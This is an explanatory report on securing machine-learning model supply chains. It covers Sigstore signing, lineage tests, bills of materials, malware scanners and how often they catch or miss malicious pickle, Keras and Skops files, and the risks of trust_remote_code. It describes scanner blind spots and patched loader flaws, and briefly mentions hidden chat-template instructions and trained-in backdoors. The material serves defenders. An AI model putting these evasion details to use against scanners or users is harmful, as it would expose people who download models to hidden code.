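4. It records the signature in a public log. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, runs a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Organisations that sign with their own keys can skip this step.
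5. The user's tool checks the signature and the signer's identity, then recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the manifest.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signed manifest for a whole collection of files. If publishers signed each file separately, users would have to collect and check many signatures, and the files could become inconsistent with each other. With a single manifest, someone who needs only the safetensors files can still check just those.

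Private keys can leak, and a thief can then sign anything. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) explains how Sigstore reduces this risk. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and the software creates a new key pair. Sigstore then issues a certificate, typically valid for only ten minutes, that links the public key to the publisher's account. After signing, the publisher no longer needs the private key.

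Computing digests takes most of the time needed to sign a model. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues signed the 30 GB repository of Llama-3.1-8B in about 1.5 seconds and the 2.3 TB Llama-3.1-405B in 32 minutes. A first check of the smaller model would probably take longer than 1.5 seconds, because the server could read recently used files from memory instead of disk. Checking a signature requires computing the same digests, so an organisation may not want to do it every time a very large model starts.

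### A worked example with one changed file

Suppose a publisher signs a toy model made of three text files, each containing a single word. The table gives the first eight characters of each real SHA-256 digest.

| File | Signed content | Digest in the manifest | Content on the user's disk | Digest the user computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | test | `9f86d081` | test | `9f86d081` |
| `weights.txt` | abc | `ba7816bf` | abc | `ba7816bf` |
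| `chat_template.jinja` | hello | `2cf24dba` | Hello | `185f8db3` |

If someone changes one letter in the chat template, its digest changes completely, and verification fails because every listed file has to match.

The attacker could put the new digest in the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest. The attacker could also sign the edited manifest with another key. That signature would be valid, so the user has to check that it comes from the right signer. The OMS command for Sigstore signatures therefore asks for the expected identity and login provider:

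```shell
model_signing verify ./example-model \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "EXPECTED_SIGNER" \
  --identity_provider "EXPECTED_PROVIDER"
```

A simpler attack is to delete the signature. This works against anyone who checks signatures when they exist but also accepts unsigned models.

The changed template would also pass the signature check if the publisher had signed only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that partial signing is common and that publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole bundle. A reviewer should therefore check which files the manifest lists and treat any others as unsigned.

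### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that the listed files have not changed since somebody with control of the named identity signed them. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that the signature does not show what the model does or how its maker produced it.

A malicious publisher can sign malware. The account behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed its repository, and the signature would have passed a check for `Open-OSS` but failed one for OpenAI. Users therefore need to learn the right identity from outside the repository.

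Signing also comes too late to stop poisoned training data or tampering during training. Google's (2025) guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. That condition can fail. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports that ByteDance fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a training process. A signature on the finished model would not have revealed the damage to its weights. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between.

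If the hub signs uploads with the user's hub login, anyone who steals that login can sign too. The risk is realistic, since researchers cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens. The public log would contain the thief's signature, but the publisher would have to monitor the log to notice it.

The publisher's signature also stops being useful once somebody modifies the model. Quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely, changes the weights and therefore their digests. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this gap between the signed original and the compressed copy people run. Whoever makes the copy needs to sign it, and the user has to trust that person as well as the original publisher. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some systems combine models,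 adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) and prompt templates at run time. Separate signatures on those parts don't show that anyone approved the combination.

### Who signs models in 2026

According to CoSAI, every Nvidia model published in the company's NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature. The claim doesn't cover other companies' models in the catalogue. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures on download is still manual.

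It is less clear whether Google's Kaggle has fully adopted OMS. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says the project "integrated" OMS into Kaggle, but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, the hub automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. An assessor should check whether a particular model is signed instead of assuming that all Kaggle models are.

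Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits with GPG, an older system in which they manage their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of models. The share may have risen since. Few publishers used this type of signature on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, either. Many of the signatures there could not be verified, and PyPI eventually dropped support for them. Automatic signing during upload seems much more likely to catch on.

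Most models an organisation downloads will therefore probably have no useful signature. After review, the organisation can sign the files with its own key, and production systems can refuse anything without that signature. This proves that the files in production are the ones somebody reviewed, but it doesn't prove who made the model.

### Attesting to a training run

A signature on a manifest is a simple attestation, a signed statement about some files. Publishers can also sign statements about how they built a model or how it scored on a test. Users still have to decide whether to believe these statements, but a publisher can't easily deny having made one that turns out to be false.

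For ordinary software, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a build record should contain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the builder's identity, the build instructions, parameters, environment variables and digests of dependencies. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare training to a build, with training code as the source code and training data as some of the dependencies. The table extends that comparison to show what a record of a training run would need.

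| SLSA record | Equivalent for a training run |
|---|---|
| Builder's identity | The training service, signing with a key that researchers can't use |
| Build instructions | The training code at an exact commit |
| Parameters | Learning rate, number of steps, random seeds and data order |
| Environment | Software versions, container image and hardware |
| Dependency digests | Digests of the base model, datasets and tokenizer |
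| Output digests | Digests of the finished model's files |

Large models usually go through several stages of training, often on different data, so each stage needs its own record. The output digests of one stage should match the input digests of the next. Otherwise somebody could swap the weights between stages without the change appearing in the records.

Such a record is much harder to check than a software build. A sceptic can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and compare the results, but repeating a large training run could cost millions of dollars and might still produce slightly different weights. Cryptographers have developed ways to prove that a training run was done correctly, but Meiklejohn and colleagues say that nobody has shown these working at reasonable cost for large models. Users therefore have to trust the system that wrote the record.

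Publishers may also refuse to reveal their training data. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose publishing a commitment instead, a short value that fixes the list of items without revealing it. If a novelist later asks whether a book was on the list, the publisher can prove the answer without disclosing the other items. However, the commitment alone doesn't prove that the publisher trained on exactly that list.

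Standards in this area are still at an early stage. OMS currently signs files, and support for provenance records is a future aim. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* cites a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (an internet standards body) on attestations from training data through to a model's output.

### What the base-model field can tell a reviewer

Publishers on Hugging Face can name a model's parent in a metadata field called `base_model`. Organisations can use this declared lineage to find affected derivatives when a base model turns out to have a flaw, and to see whose licence terms a derivative may inherit. But publishers may leave the field empty or name the wrong model.

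There doesn't seem to be a reliable overall rate for missing or wrong entries. Counting empty fields would overstate how many entries are missing, because an empty field is correct for a model trained from scratch. Finding wrong entries requires independent evidence of where each model came from. Stalnaker (2025), in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, analysed 760,460 models and noted at the outset that researchers knew little about the relationships between models.

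Some publishers have a reason to hide a model's parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives the example of a startup that further trains another company's model and claims to have built it from scratch, which lets it avoid the original licence. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports with evidence that some supposedly independent models may have been built from existing ones. A reviewer who doubts the declared parent, or finds none declared, can test for one.

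### Testing whether one model derives from another

A model usually still behaves somewhat like its parent after further training. The test by Nikolić and colleagues measures this similarity using only the models' outputs, so it also works on a model behind a web service.

The tester sends the same short, random prompts to a suspected parent and a suspected child, then compares the first token (a word or piece of a word) that each produces. Obvious continuations are useless here, because almost any model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way. The similarity score is the share of prompts on which the two models agree:

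μ = matching first tokens ÷ number of prompts

The outputs of unrelated models sometimes match too, so the tester also compares the child with several control models that do similar work but can't be its ancestors, giving each control a score μᵢ. A z-test then estimates how easily chance could explain the difference between μ and each μᵢ. The tester reports a derivation only if the suspected parent scores significantly higher than every control. The Holm–Bonferroni adjustment makes the thresholds stricter to allow for the number of comparisons, keeping the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

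For example, suppose that the suspected parent agrees with the child on 40% of 1,000 prompts, while two controls agree with it on 30% and 37%. The standard z-test for two proportions is

z = (μ − μᵢ) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ T)

where p is the average of the two scores and T is the number of prompts. For the first control, z is about 4.7, so chance is a very poor explanation. For the second, z is only 1.4, which gives a p-value of about 0.08. That is above the 0.05 threshold, so the tester doesn't report a derivation. If the percentages stayed the same with 3,000 prompts, the second z would rise to 2.4 and the p-value would fall below 0.01. The suspected parent would then pass.

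More prompts therefore help to find real derivatives, but they also make small similarities between unrelated models count as significant. Nikolić and colleagues saw both effects in tests on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the derivations the tester reported were real (precision), and it found 80–90% of all real derivations (recall). Precision fell as the number of prompts increased. Choosing more informative prompts gave similar results with only 500.

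Results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With four randomly chosen controls, precision was 55% on a benchmark of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied one. If all the controls are general chatbots, a coding model will probably look suspiciously similar to any other coding model. The test can also miss a real derivative if a control was secretly derived from the suspected parent, because the baseline is then too high.

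This method identifies at most one parent, but a model can have several ancestors if people train it in stages or merge models. Qiu and colleagues handle this by repeating a test. They measure how far the target model's outputs are from those of each candidate, then take the candidate that is closest compared with the average. To check whether its lead could be due to chance, they randomly reassign the distances among the candidates 1,000 times. If a lead that large appears in no more than 5% of the shuffles, they add the candidate to a list of likely ancestors and test the rest again. They stop when no remaining candidate passes.

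When two of the 50 candidates were real ancestors, the method's list included both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models. The method also performed better than earlier methods when no candidate was a parent. Earlier methods test each candidate separately, so each additional candidate adds another chance of a false match. The new method uses 100,000 prompts by default, although results levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000.

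Its mathematical guarantee only limits the chance of missing a real ancestor, assuming enough prompts. The list may still include models that aren't ancestors, and it will omit any ancestor that wasn't among the candidates.

For now, both tests are better for deciding what to investigate than for proving misconduct. Nikolić and colleagues tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and Qiu and colleagues up to 3 billion, well below the size of many models that organisations use. Nikolić and colleagues also did not test models whose developers had deliberately disguised their origin. An unexpected match is a good reason to ask the publisher for training records, but a negative result is weak evidence that a model is original.

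### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists a model's components, sources and licences in one machine-readable file. An organisation can then search all its models at once, for example to find those trained on a dataset it no longer wants to use.

The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, both began with ordinary software. CycloneDX has a version for machine learning, and the standards body Ecma has adopted the format as ECMA-424. SPDX became an international standard in 2021, and version 3.0 later added profiles for AI models and datasets. CoSAI notes that SPDX could also hold the manifest for a signature, though it considers the format more elaborate than signing requires.

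Governments have mostly treated bills of materials as a software issue. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of products with digital elements to draw up a machine-readable bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies. The requirement doesn't specify what to record about a model's training data or base model, so a reviewer may learn little about the model from a compliant bill.

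Tools can generate a bill of materials from a model's Hugging Face page. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a generator from the security organisation OWASP to do this for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The bills, all in CycloneDX format, scored 54 out of 100 on average for completeness, and the best scored under 69.

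Even a score of 54 overstates how useful the bills are for vetting. Up to 20 points come from required fields that describe the bill itself, such as the format's name and version number, and every bill had all of them. The part of the score for model-card information, which is more useful for vetting, averaged only about 20%.

| Information | Share of bills that contain it | Where a reviewer can look for it |
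|---|---|---|
| Licence | 73% | Licence file in the repository, and the base model's terms |
| Link to a code repository | 59% | The publisher's own website |
| Datasets | 39% | Research paper, or a question to the publisher |
| Technical limitations | 17% | Model card and the organisation's own tests |
| Research paper | 14% | The publisher's announcement |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% | Model card and the organisation's own tests |
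| Meaningful description | 0.2% | Model card |

None of the 97,940 bills had an entry for intended use, although many model cards explain what a model is for. The generator probably failed to extract the information, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its limitations may have affected the results. This may also partly explain why so few descriptions were meaningful. A reviewer should therefore read the model card before recording information as undisclosed.

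A high score doesn't show that a publisher is trustworthy either. Many of the 269 top-scoring models were compressed or redistributed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen. A copy can include its parent's documentation as well as its weights, and the fake Privacy Filter's copied model card might also have produced a respectable bill of materials.

A generated bill of materials is a reasonable first draft. The reviewer can add the exact revision, the digest of every file and the base model's revision, then mark each remaining entry as checked, claimed by the publisher or unknown. The digests matter most, because without them nobody can be sure which files the bill describes.

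## Malware scanning of uploaded files and how much it catches

A malicious model can have correct digests, a valid signature and a complete bill of materials, so finding malware requires examining what the files contain or what they do when they run. Hugging Face scans every upload automatically, and an organisation can run several of the same tools itself. In tests, these tools catch many attacks but miss some and raise many false alarms.

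### Hugging Face's scanning pipeline

The hub scans files with the antivirus tool ClamAV and gives each one a badge that marks it as ok or infected, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, which can take a few minutes, or the scan may have failed. If any file in a repository is unsafe, visitors see a warning.

A separate check reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the functions and classes the file would import. The hub shows this list beside the file and highlights suspicious entries. Hugging Face warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof" and says it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

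Cisco, whose security division develops ClamAV, says an update lets the scanner detect risky code in common model formats such as `.pt` and `.pkl`. The same Hugging Face documentation says ClamAV doesn't detect pickle exploits, but that page is probably out of date, since it still describes safetensors as an experiment.

Hugging Face's hub uses outside scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Protect AI's scanner compares files with a catalogue of known threats. JFrog's analyses any code it finds in a model file, because such code "is not always malicious" (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*). VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that its results would also appear on the hub's file pages.

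Digregorio and colleagues found that Hugging Face combines these results by showing the most severe label from any scanner. One scanner can therefore catch a malicious file that another misses, but a single false alarm is enough to mark a harmless file as unsafe.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at the labels on pickle files in 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of the 8,859 files with a valid result, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Another 685 pickle files had no valid result. The researchers counted all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless in their later tests. The "caution" label is also of little help to a reviewer, because a third of the files with a valid result have it.

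### How scanners decide

A static scanner for pickle files has to find the pickle data inside the model file, read its instructions and work out which functions they import. It then compares those functions with a blocklist of dangerous ones, an allowlist of permitted ones, or both. A runtime scanner instead loads the model in isolation and records what happens.

| Method | What causes an alarm | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
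|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | A function on the list | A dangerous function that nobody has listed | A harmless model that needs a listed function |
| Allowlist | Any function not on the list | An attack that uses only permitted functions | A genuine model from an unfamiliar library |
| Runtime | A harmful action during the test | Code that stays inactive during the test | Normal library activity that resembles an attack |

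Blocklists are hard to complete because Python and its libraries offer many ways to do the same thing. Adding more functions to the list doesn't fully solve the problem, since a function can be harmless in one model and dangerous in another, depending on how the file uses it.

Static scanners can also fail before they check a file against the list. A machine-learning framework may open a file that the scanner can't, so the model loads normally without its contents being inspected. Compression can also hide malware from general antivirus tools. Düzgün reports that antivirus engines didn't detect the compressed trojan in one of Mir2k's GGUF files.

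These weaknesses have affected Hugging Face. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models there that the hub's scans had not marked as unsafe. Cloudsmith notes that researchers have since found critical flaws in PickleScan, the hub's pickle scanner. Qin and colleagues discovered another blind spot in 2026. An organisation that runs its own scanner should therefore keep it up to date, record its version with each result, and rescan approved models after major updates.

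Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, simulates a file's pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then tries to judge from context how the file uses each sensitive function. In their test, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The best existing scanner did much worse on the same files. However, the test set included attacks that the researchers had discovered themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing.

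### Nine tools on the same models

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) assembled 252 harmless pickle models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) later ran more tools on the same set. The table combines both papers' results. Two of the tools are restricted loaders, which block forbidden functions while a model loads, so for them a false alarm is a harmless model that fails to load.

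| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static, blocklist | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Static, both kinds of list | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Static, blocklist and known flaws | 82 | 91 |
| Fickling | Static, allowlist | 2 | 252 |
| ModelTracer | Runtime | 44 | 0 |
| DynaHug | Runtime, trained on normal behaviour | 84 | 252 |
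| ModelShield | Runtime | 47 | 0 |
| PyTorch weights-only | Restricted loader | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader, separate list for each library | 84 | 51 |

ModelScan and PickleScan raised their 16 false alarms because they block `getattr`, a basic Python function that many harmless models use. Five of the nine attacks that ModelScan missed used functions that weren't on its blocklist. Another three loaded more data while running, which a static scanner can't follow.

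Some of the extreme scores are due more to the test than to the tool. Fickling caught only two attacks in this test because it couldn't read PyTorch's archive format. DynaHug had learned what is normal from text-generation models, so it treated every other kind of model as suspicious.

ModelShield, the tool that Ali and Case built, missed 37 of the 84. In 23 of those cases the hidden code ran but did nothing harmful, usually just printing a message. Another nine needed Windows or software missing from the test machine, four failed before doing anything, and one contained no payload. Ali and Case argue that none of these was a classification error. That is fair if the question is whether a model did damage, but a reviewer would still want to know that a stranger's model can run code, even if that code is harmless today.

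### What PickleBall blocks

The two restricted loaders stopped all 84 attacks but also rejected many harmless models. PyTorch's weights-only setting, which uses one short allowlist for every model, rejected 38% of the harmless ones. PickleBall reduced this to 20% by making a separate allowlist for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find the functions a genuine model would need, then blocks everything else during loading. Making a list took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing it added less than 3% to the loading time on average.

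Most of PickleBall's failures came from one library, YOLOv11. PickleBall couldn't load 36 of the 51 image-recognition models made with it, mainly because those files refer to the same component by inconsistent names. Other models failed because they included training metadata that wasn't part of the library's definition of the model, or because the library loaded another pickle file later. For most of the 16 libraries tested, PickleBall loaded every model.

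An organisation can therefore test a restricted loader on the libraries it uses, instead of assuming that one model in five will fail. But people may be tempted to turn off the protection when models fail to load. The text-analysis library flair, for example, turns off PyTorch's weights-only setting in its own code because its models would not load otherwise, and its users may not know that it is off.

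A restricted loader blocked all 84 attacks, but Kellas and colleagues say that an attacker might still be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful. They knew of no such attack.

Pickle is also becoming less common in new models, which makes strict rules easier to apply. Kellas and colleagues found it in about 45% of popular repositories in March 2025, while Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of repositories created over roughly the next year. The two studies identified pickle files somewhat differently, so the decline may be smaller than it looks.

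### When a scanner gives no answer

Published accuracy scores often leave out files that a scanner failed to analyse. *Beyond F1*, an eBay study (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), measured this with artificial pickle and PyTorch files. It grouped near-identical files, which gave 70 malicious and 65 harmless groups.

ModelScan classified only 67 of the 135 groups, all of them correctly. It returned no verdict for 48 of the 70 malicious groups, so anyone who treated a missing verdict as a pass would have let all 48 through.

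ModelAudit flagged all 70 malicious groups but also 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Adding the other two scanners, ModelScan and Fickling, didn't improve on this. The researchers counted a file as flagged if any scanner flagged it, so extra scanners could provide a result when another failed but couldn't cancel a false alarm. The harmless files may have been unusually difficult, since many stored objects in custom ways that a strict scanner might reasonably flag.

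An organisation should treat "scan failed", "timed out" and "format not supported" as separate results, none of which counts as a pass. It can then send those models to another tool or to a person.

### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Digregorio and colleagues tested Keras with its safe mode and Skops, a Hugging Face library for saving scikit-learn models without pickle. The developers of both promoted their formats as safer ways to share complete models. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in each, and every one allowed a model to run an attacker's code.

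A Keras model's description could name functions from outside Keras, and the library would run them. After the developers restricted this, the researchers found that an attacker could misuse Keras's own functions, even to switch off safe mode. The remaining flaw was that Keras ignored safe mode when loading models in the older HDF5 format.

Skops asks users to approve any unfamiliar types before it loads a model. In two of its flaws, the software checked one part of the model's description and then acted on another, so the user could approve something harmless while the model ran something else. The last flaw was in the tool that creates model cards, which opened any file that wasn't a Skops archive with a pickle-based loader, without warning the user.

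The Keras and Skops formats both describe models in JSON, which is only text, so the danger comes from the library that turns this text back into working Python objects. The developers have fixed all six flaws, so organisations should use at least Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0.

With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their exploits several weeks after the flaws became public. They didn't disguise the files. They also uploaded Keras models with and without Lambda layers, which can contain Python code.

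| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit: outside functions | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras exploit: misuse of Keras's own functions | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Keras exploit: older HDF5 format | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two Skops exploits: mismatched checks | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops exploit: pickle-based loader | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
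| Harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Keras models without one | No issue | No issue | Safe |

PickleScan and ClamAV detected none of the exploits. The worst result was for the two Skops files, which the hub labelled "Safe" although none of its scanners supported their format. The accurate label would have been "Not scanned". Cloudsmith's example policy accepts only models that the hub has marked "SAFE", so it would have let both files in.

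Two harmless models were labelled "Unsafe" because they contained a Lambda layer that did nothing. Reviewers who see many such warnings may start to ignore them. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* reports that, on the hub, some models marked "Dangerous" are harmless and some malicious ones lack that mark.

The test results apply to the scanners as they were in 2025, and the companies may have improved them since. An organisation can check current coverage by asking each supplier for a list of supported formats and comparing it with the formats its teams download.

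### How safety labels change trust

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. The researchers didn't reveal that the study was about security. They showed participants short pieces of code for loading a shared model and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each one.

Turning on Keras's safe mode raised the average comfort score from 4.5 to 7.8 and reduced the number of people worried about the model running arbitrary code from 44 to 8. PyTorch's weights-only setting had a smaller effect, raising comfort from 5.9 to 7.0 and reducing the number worried from 28 to 13.

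Participants therefore gained more confidence from the setting the researchers had broken. The word "safe" may explain some of this. But people using the weights-only setting also have to get the model's code separately, and participants may reasonably have seen that as another risk.

Scanning also increased trust, with 39 of the 53 participants saying they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face. The sample was small and came from social media and personal contacts, so the exact proportion may not apply to other developers. Still, an organisation's staff may not know what a "Safe" label covers. Its internal registry could show which tools scanned a model, when, and whether they supported its format.

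### How many malicious models a large scan found

Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026 to find out how common malicious models are on hubs, which a set of collected samples can't show. They took 105,000 models from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle.

ModelShield loads each model, runs it on made-up input and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open files, start programs or use the network. It links each call to the model operation that caused it, so it can ignore the library's normal activity. It then compares the sequence of calls with 195 attack patterns. For example, it raises an alarm if a model reads a password file and then sends data to another computer, but not if the model only reads the file.

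The scan found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 models from that site. At the same rate, ModelScope would have had about 12 and Kaggle about four. Their absence probably means that attackers and security researchers prefer the largest hub. It is only weak evidence that the other two sites screen uploads better, because neither documents any scanning of its own.

Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was presented as a Qwen2 model needing about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kB, which a reviewer could have spotted from the file size alone. It gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer, and people downloaded it 108 times over three days without any of the hub's scanners flagging it. The other collected information about the user's machine and sent it over the internet. Many of the remaining 39 may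 have been tests or demonstrations, although they still ran code that users hadn't asked for.

Four static scanners examined the same 41 models.

| Scanner | Malicious models caught (of 41) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 23 | 56% |
| Fickling | 33 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% |

The three files ModelAudit missed were ones it never finished scanning. An organisation that rejected every model with an unfinished scan would have blocked all 41.

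ModelShield caught all 41 because the sample contains only models it had detected. As a separate check on what it misses, Ali and Case ran all four static scanners on 10,000 of the models and manually reviewed everything the scanners flagged. Eight models were malicious, and ModelShield had found five. Of the three it missed, two crashed before the hidden code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further. The full scan therefore probably included more than 41 malicious models.

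The method can also miss code that waits for a particular input or date, needs software that isn't installed, or works only on Windows. Its list of patterns is incomplete. When Ali and Case asked GPT-5.5 to review 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed, it found one with a hidden command that no pattern covered, but it also raised some false alarms. Watching system calls can't reveal that a model has learned to give harmful answers.

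Watching models during use as well as loading seems worthwhile, because a scanner that stopped after loading would have missed the 19 of the 41 models that did nothing malicious until somebody used them.

Three copies of ModelShield could roughly keep up with new models on Hugging Face, which Cisco says gains one every seven seconds. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, not counting the download, and finished 90% of scans within 35.5 seconds. One copy can process about 4,900 models a day. But the test excluded files over 5 GB, which rules out many large language models, and new versions of existing models would add to the work.

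### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose a hub scans 105,000 models, of which 41 are malicious, as in Ali and Case's study. If the scanner catches 93% of the malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (the 1% is an assumption), it will flag about 38 malicious models and 1,050 harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
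|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 38 | 1,050 | 1,088 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 103,909 | 103,912 |
| All models | 41 | 104,959 | 105,000 |

Only 38 (3.5%) of the 1,088 alarms are real. If only the two examples of real-world malware counted, the share would be about 0.2%.

Real scanners may do worse than this. ModelAudit, the source of the 93% figure, wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless pickle models in Kellas and colleagues' set. In Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models, the four static scanners together flagged 565, of which only the eight (1.4%) were malicious.

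The study's 1,088 alarms over six weeks come to about 26 a day, which a hub could probably review with a small team. If the hub automatically deleted every flagged model, it would remove about 28 harmless models for each malicious one, so it has good reason to show a warning first and investigate before removing anything.

A hub can also use a slower tool to check the alarms from a faster one. ModelShield would need about five and a half hours to run all 1,088 flagged models on one machine. Since it missed three of the eight malicious models in the smaller check, staff should use its results to decide which models to look at first, not to clear models automatically.

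Limiting scans by file format also reduces false alarms. All 41 malicious models were in pickle or in formats that can contain it. If 9.3% of the 105,000 models used pickle, the share Qin and colleagues found in popular repositories, running the same scanner on only those models would raise about 135 alarms, of which around 28% would be real. Other formats would still need their own checks, because trojans have also been found in GGUF files.

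At the rates in the table, a firm that reviews only 50 models a year would get about one alarm every two years and encounter a malicious model about once in 50 years. Its reviewers would have time to investigate every alarm properly, for example by reading the imports, and could ask the publisher for a safetensors version or choose another model.

The firm can also use a stricter scanner. When Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan on 706 harmless models, it wrongly flagged 25% of them. That rate would be a serious burden for a hub, but a firm that reviews 50 pickle models a year would have 12 or 13 extra checks to do.

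Reviewers shouldn't dismiss an alarm just because it's probably false. In the example, a flagged model is about 90 times as likely to be malicious as a randomly chosen one. An unflagged model has about a one in 35,000 chance of being malicious, but that figure covers only the kinds of attack ModelShield can detect. The firm's risk could also be much higher than average if an attacker targets it, or if its staff choose models from the trending list.

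## Custom code, chat templates and trained-in backdoors

A repository can store its weights in safetensors, pass every malware scan and still be dangerous. Its Python files can run on the user's machine, its chat template can add hidden instructions to a conversation, and its weights can produce behaviour that is harmful only in certain circumstances. Scanners mostly look for malicious code inside the weights files, so a reviewer has to check for these dangers in other ways.

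### Custom code and the `trust_remote_code` setting

A model that needs custom code usually has an `auto_map` entry in its configuration file, which names the Python classes to use and the files that contain them. If the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers imports those files before it reads any weights. Importing a Python file runs it, so malicious code can run even if the model then fails to load.

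Few models need custom code. Siddiq and colleagues found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.7%), and in about 3% of repositories on OpenCSG and 5% on ModelScope. They identified these repositories by tags and typical file names, so the total may include models that would now load without their own code. An organisation could refuse all custom code and still use almost every model on Hugging Face. However, it might lose some of the newest models, because those with unusual designs need their own code.

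The researchers also looked for security weaknesses. They had collected 128,487 files from five hubs, and they ran three code-analysis tools on the 67,009 Python files that could run while a model loads. The table shows the results for Hugging Face.

| Tool | Repositories flagged (of 36,697) | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | `assert` statements (78% of findings) |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | Comparisons that might leak a secret through their timing (98%) |
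| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | Unsafe loading of saved data (65% of categorised weaknesses) |

Most of the Bandit and CodeQL findings are probably unimportant. An `assert` statement just stops a program when something unexpected happens. The timing alerts may come from confusion over the word "token", which often means a password in ordinary software but a piece of text in a language model.

Other findings deserve more attention. Semgrep found 494 uses of `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Bandit found 3,803 unsafe downloads from the hub, a category that covers code that fetches files without specifying a fixed revision. Such code can defeat pinning because the files it fetches may change.

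Siddiq and colleagues also tried the antivirus tool ClamAV and three scanners made for model files, including PickleScan. None of the four flagged any of the code that could run during loading. The model scanners mainly inspect saved model files, not the Python code beside them, so a clean scan is very weak evidence that a repository's code is safe.

### How developers misread the setting

The same researchers read 612 relevant discussions on GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forum to find out what developers think `trust_remote_code` does. Some developers believed the setting only allowed the library to load metadata. Others confused it with pinning and thought choosing a revision also turned on trust, or the reverse. The study doesn't show how common these mistakes are among developers, since people who post about a setting are often having trouble with it.

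Some developers understood the risk of setting `trust_remote_code=True` but still needed the model. They avoided the setting by copying the repository and editing its files, or by changing the Transformers library itself. An organisation that searches its programs for the setting would miss these workarounds, even though they may still run the publisher's code.

A reviewer should first look for an `auto_map` entry and any Python files. If Transformers already supports the model's architecture, the organisation can leave `trust_remote_code` off and use the library's code. Otherwise, somebody who knows Python should read the named files and everything they import, at the exact revision the organisation will use. Code that defines a model's layers rarely needs to open network connections, start other programs or read passwords. If nobody has time to read the code, the organisation should reject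 the model.

### The credential-stealing models of November 2026

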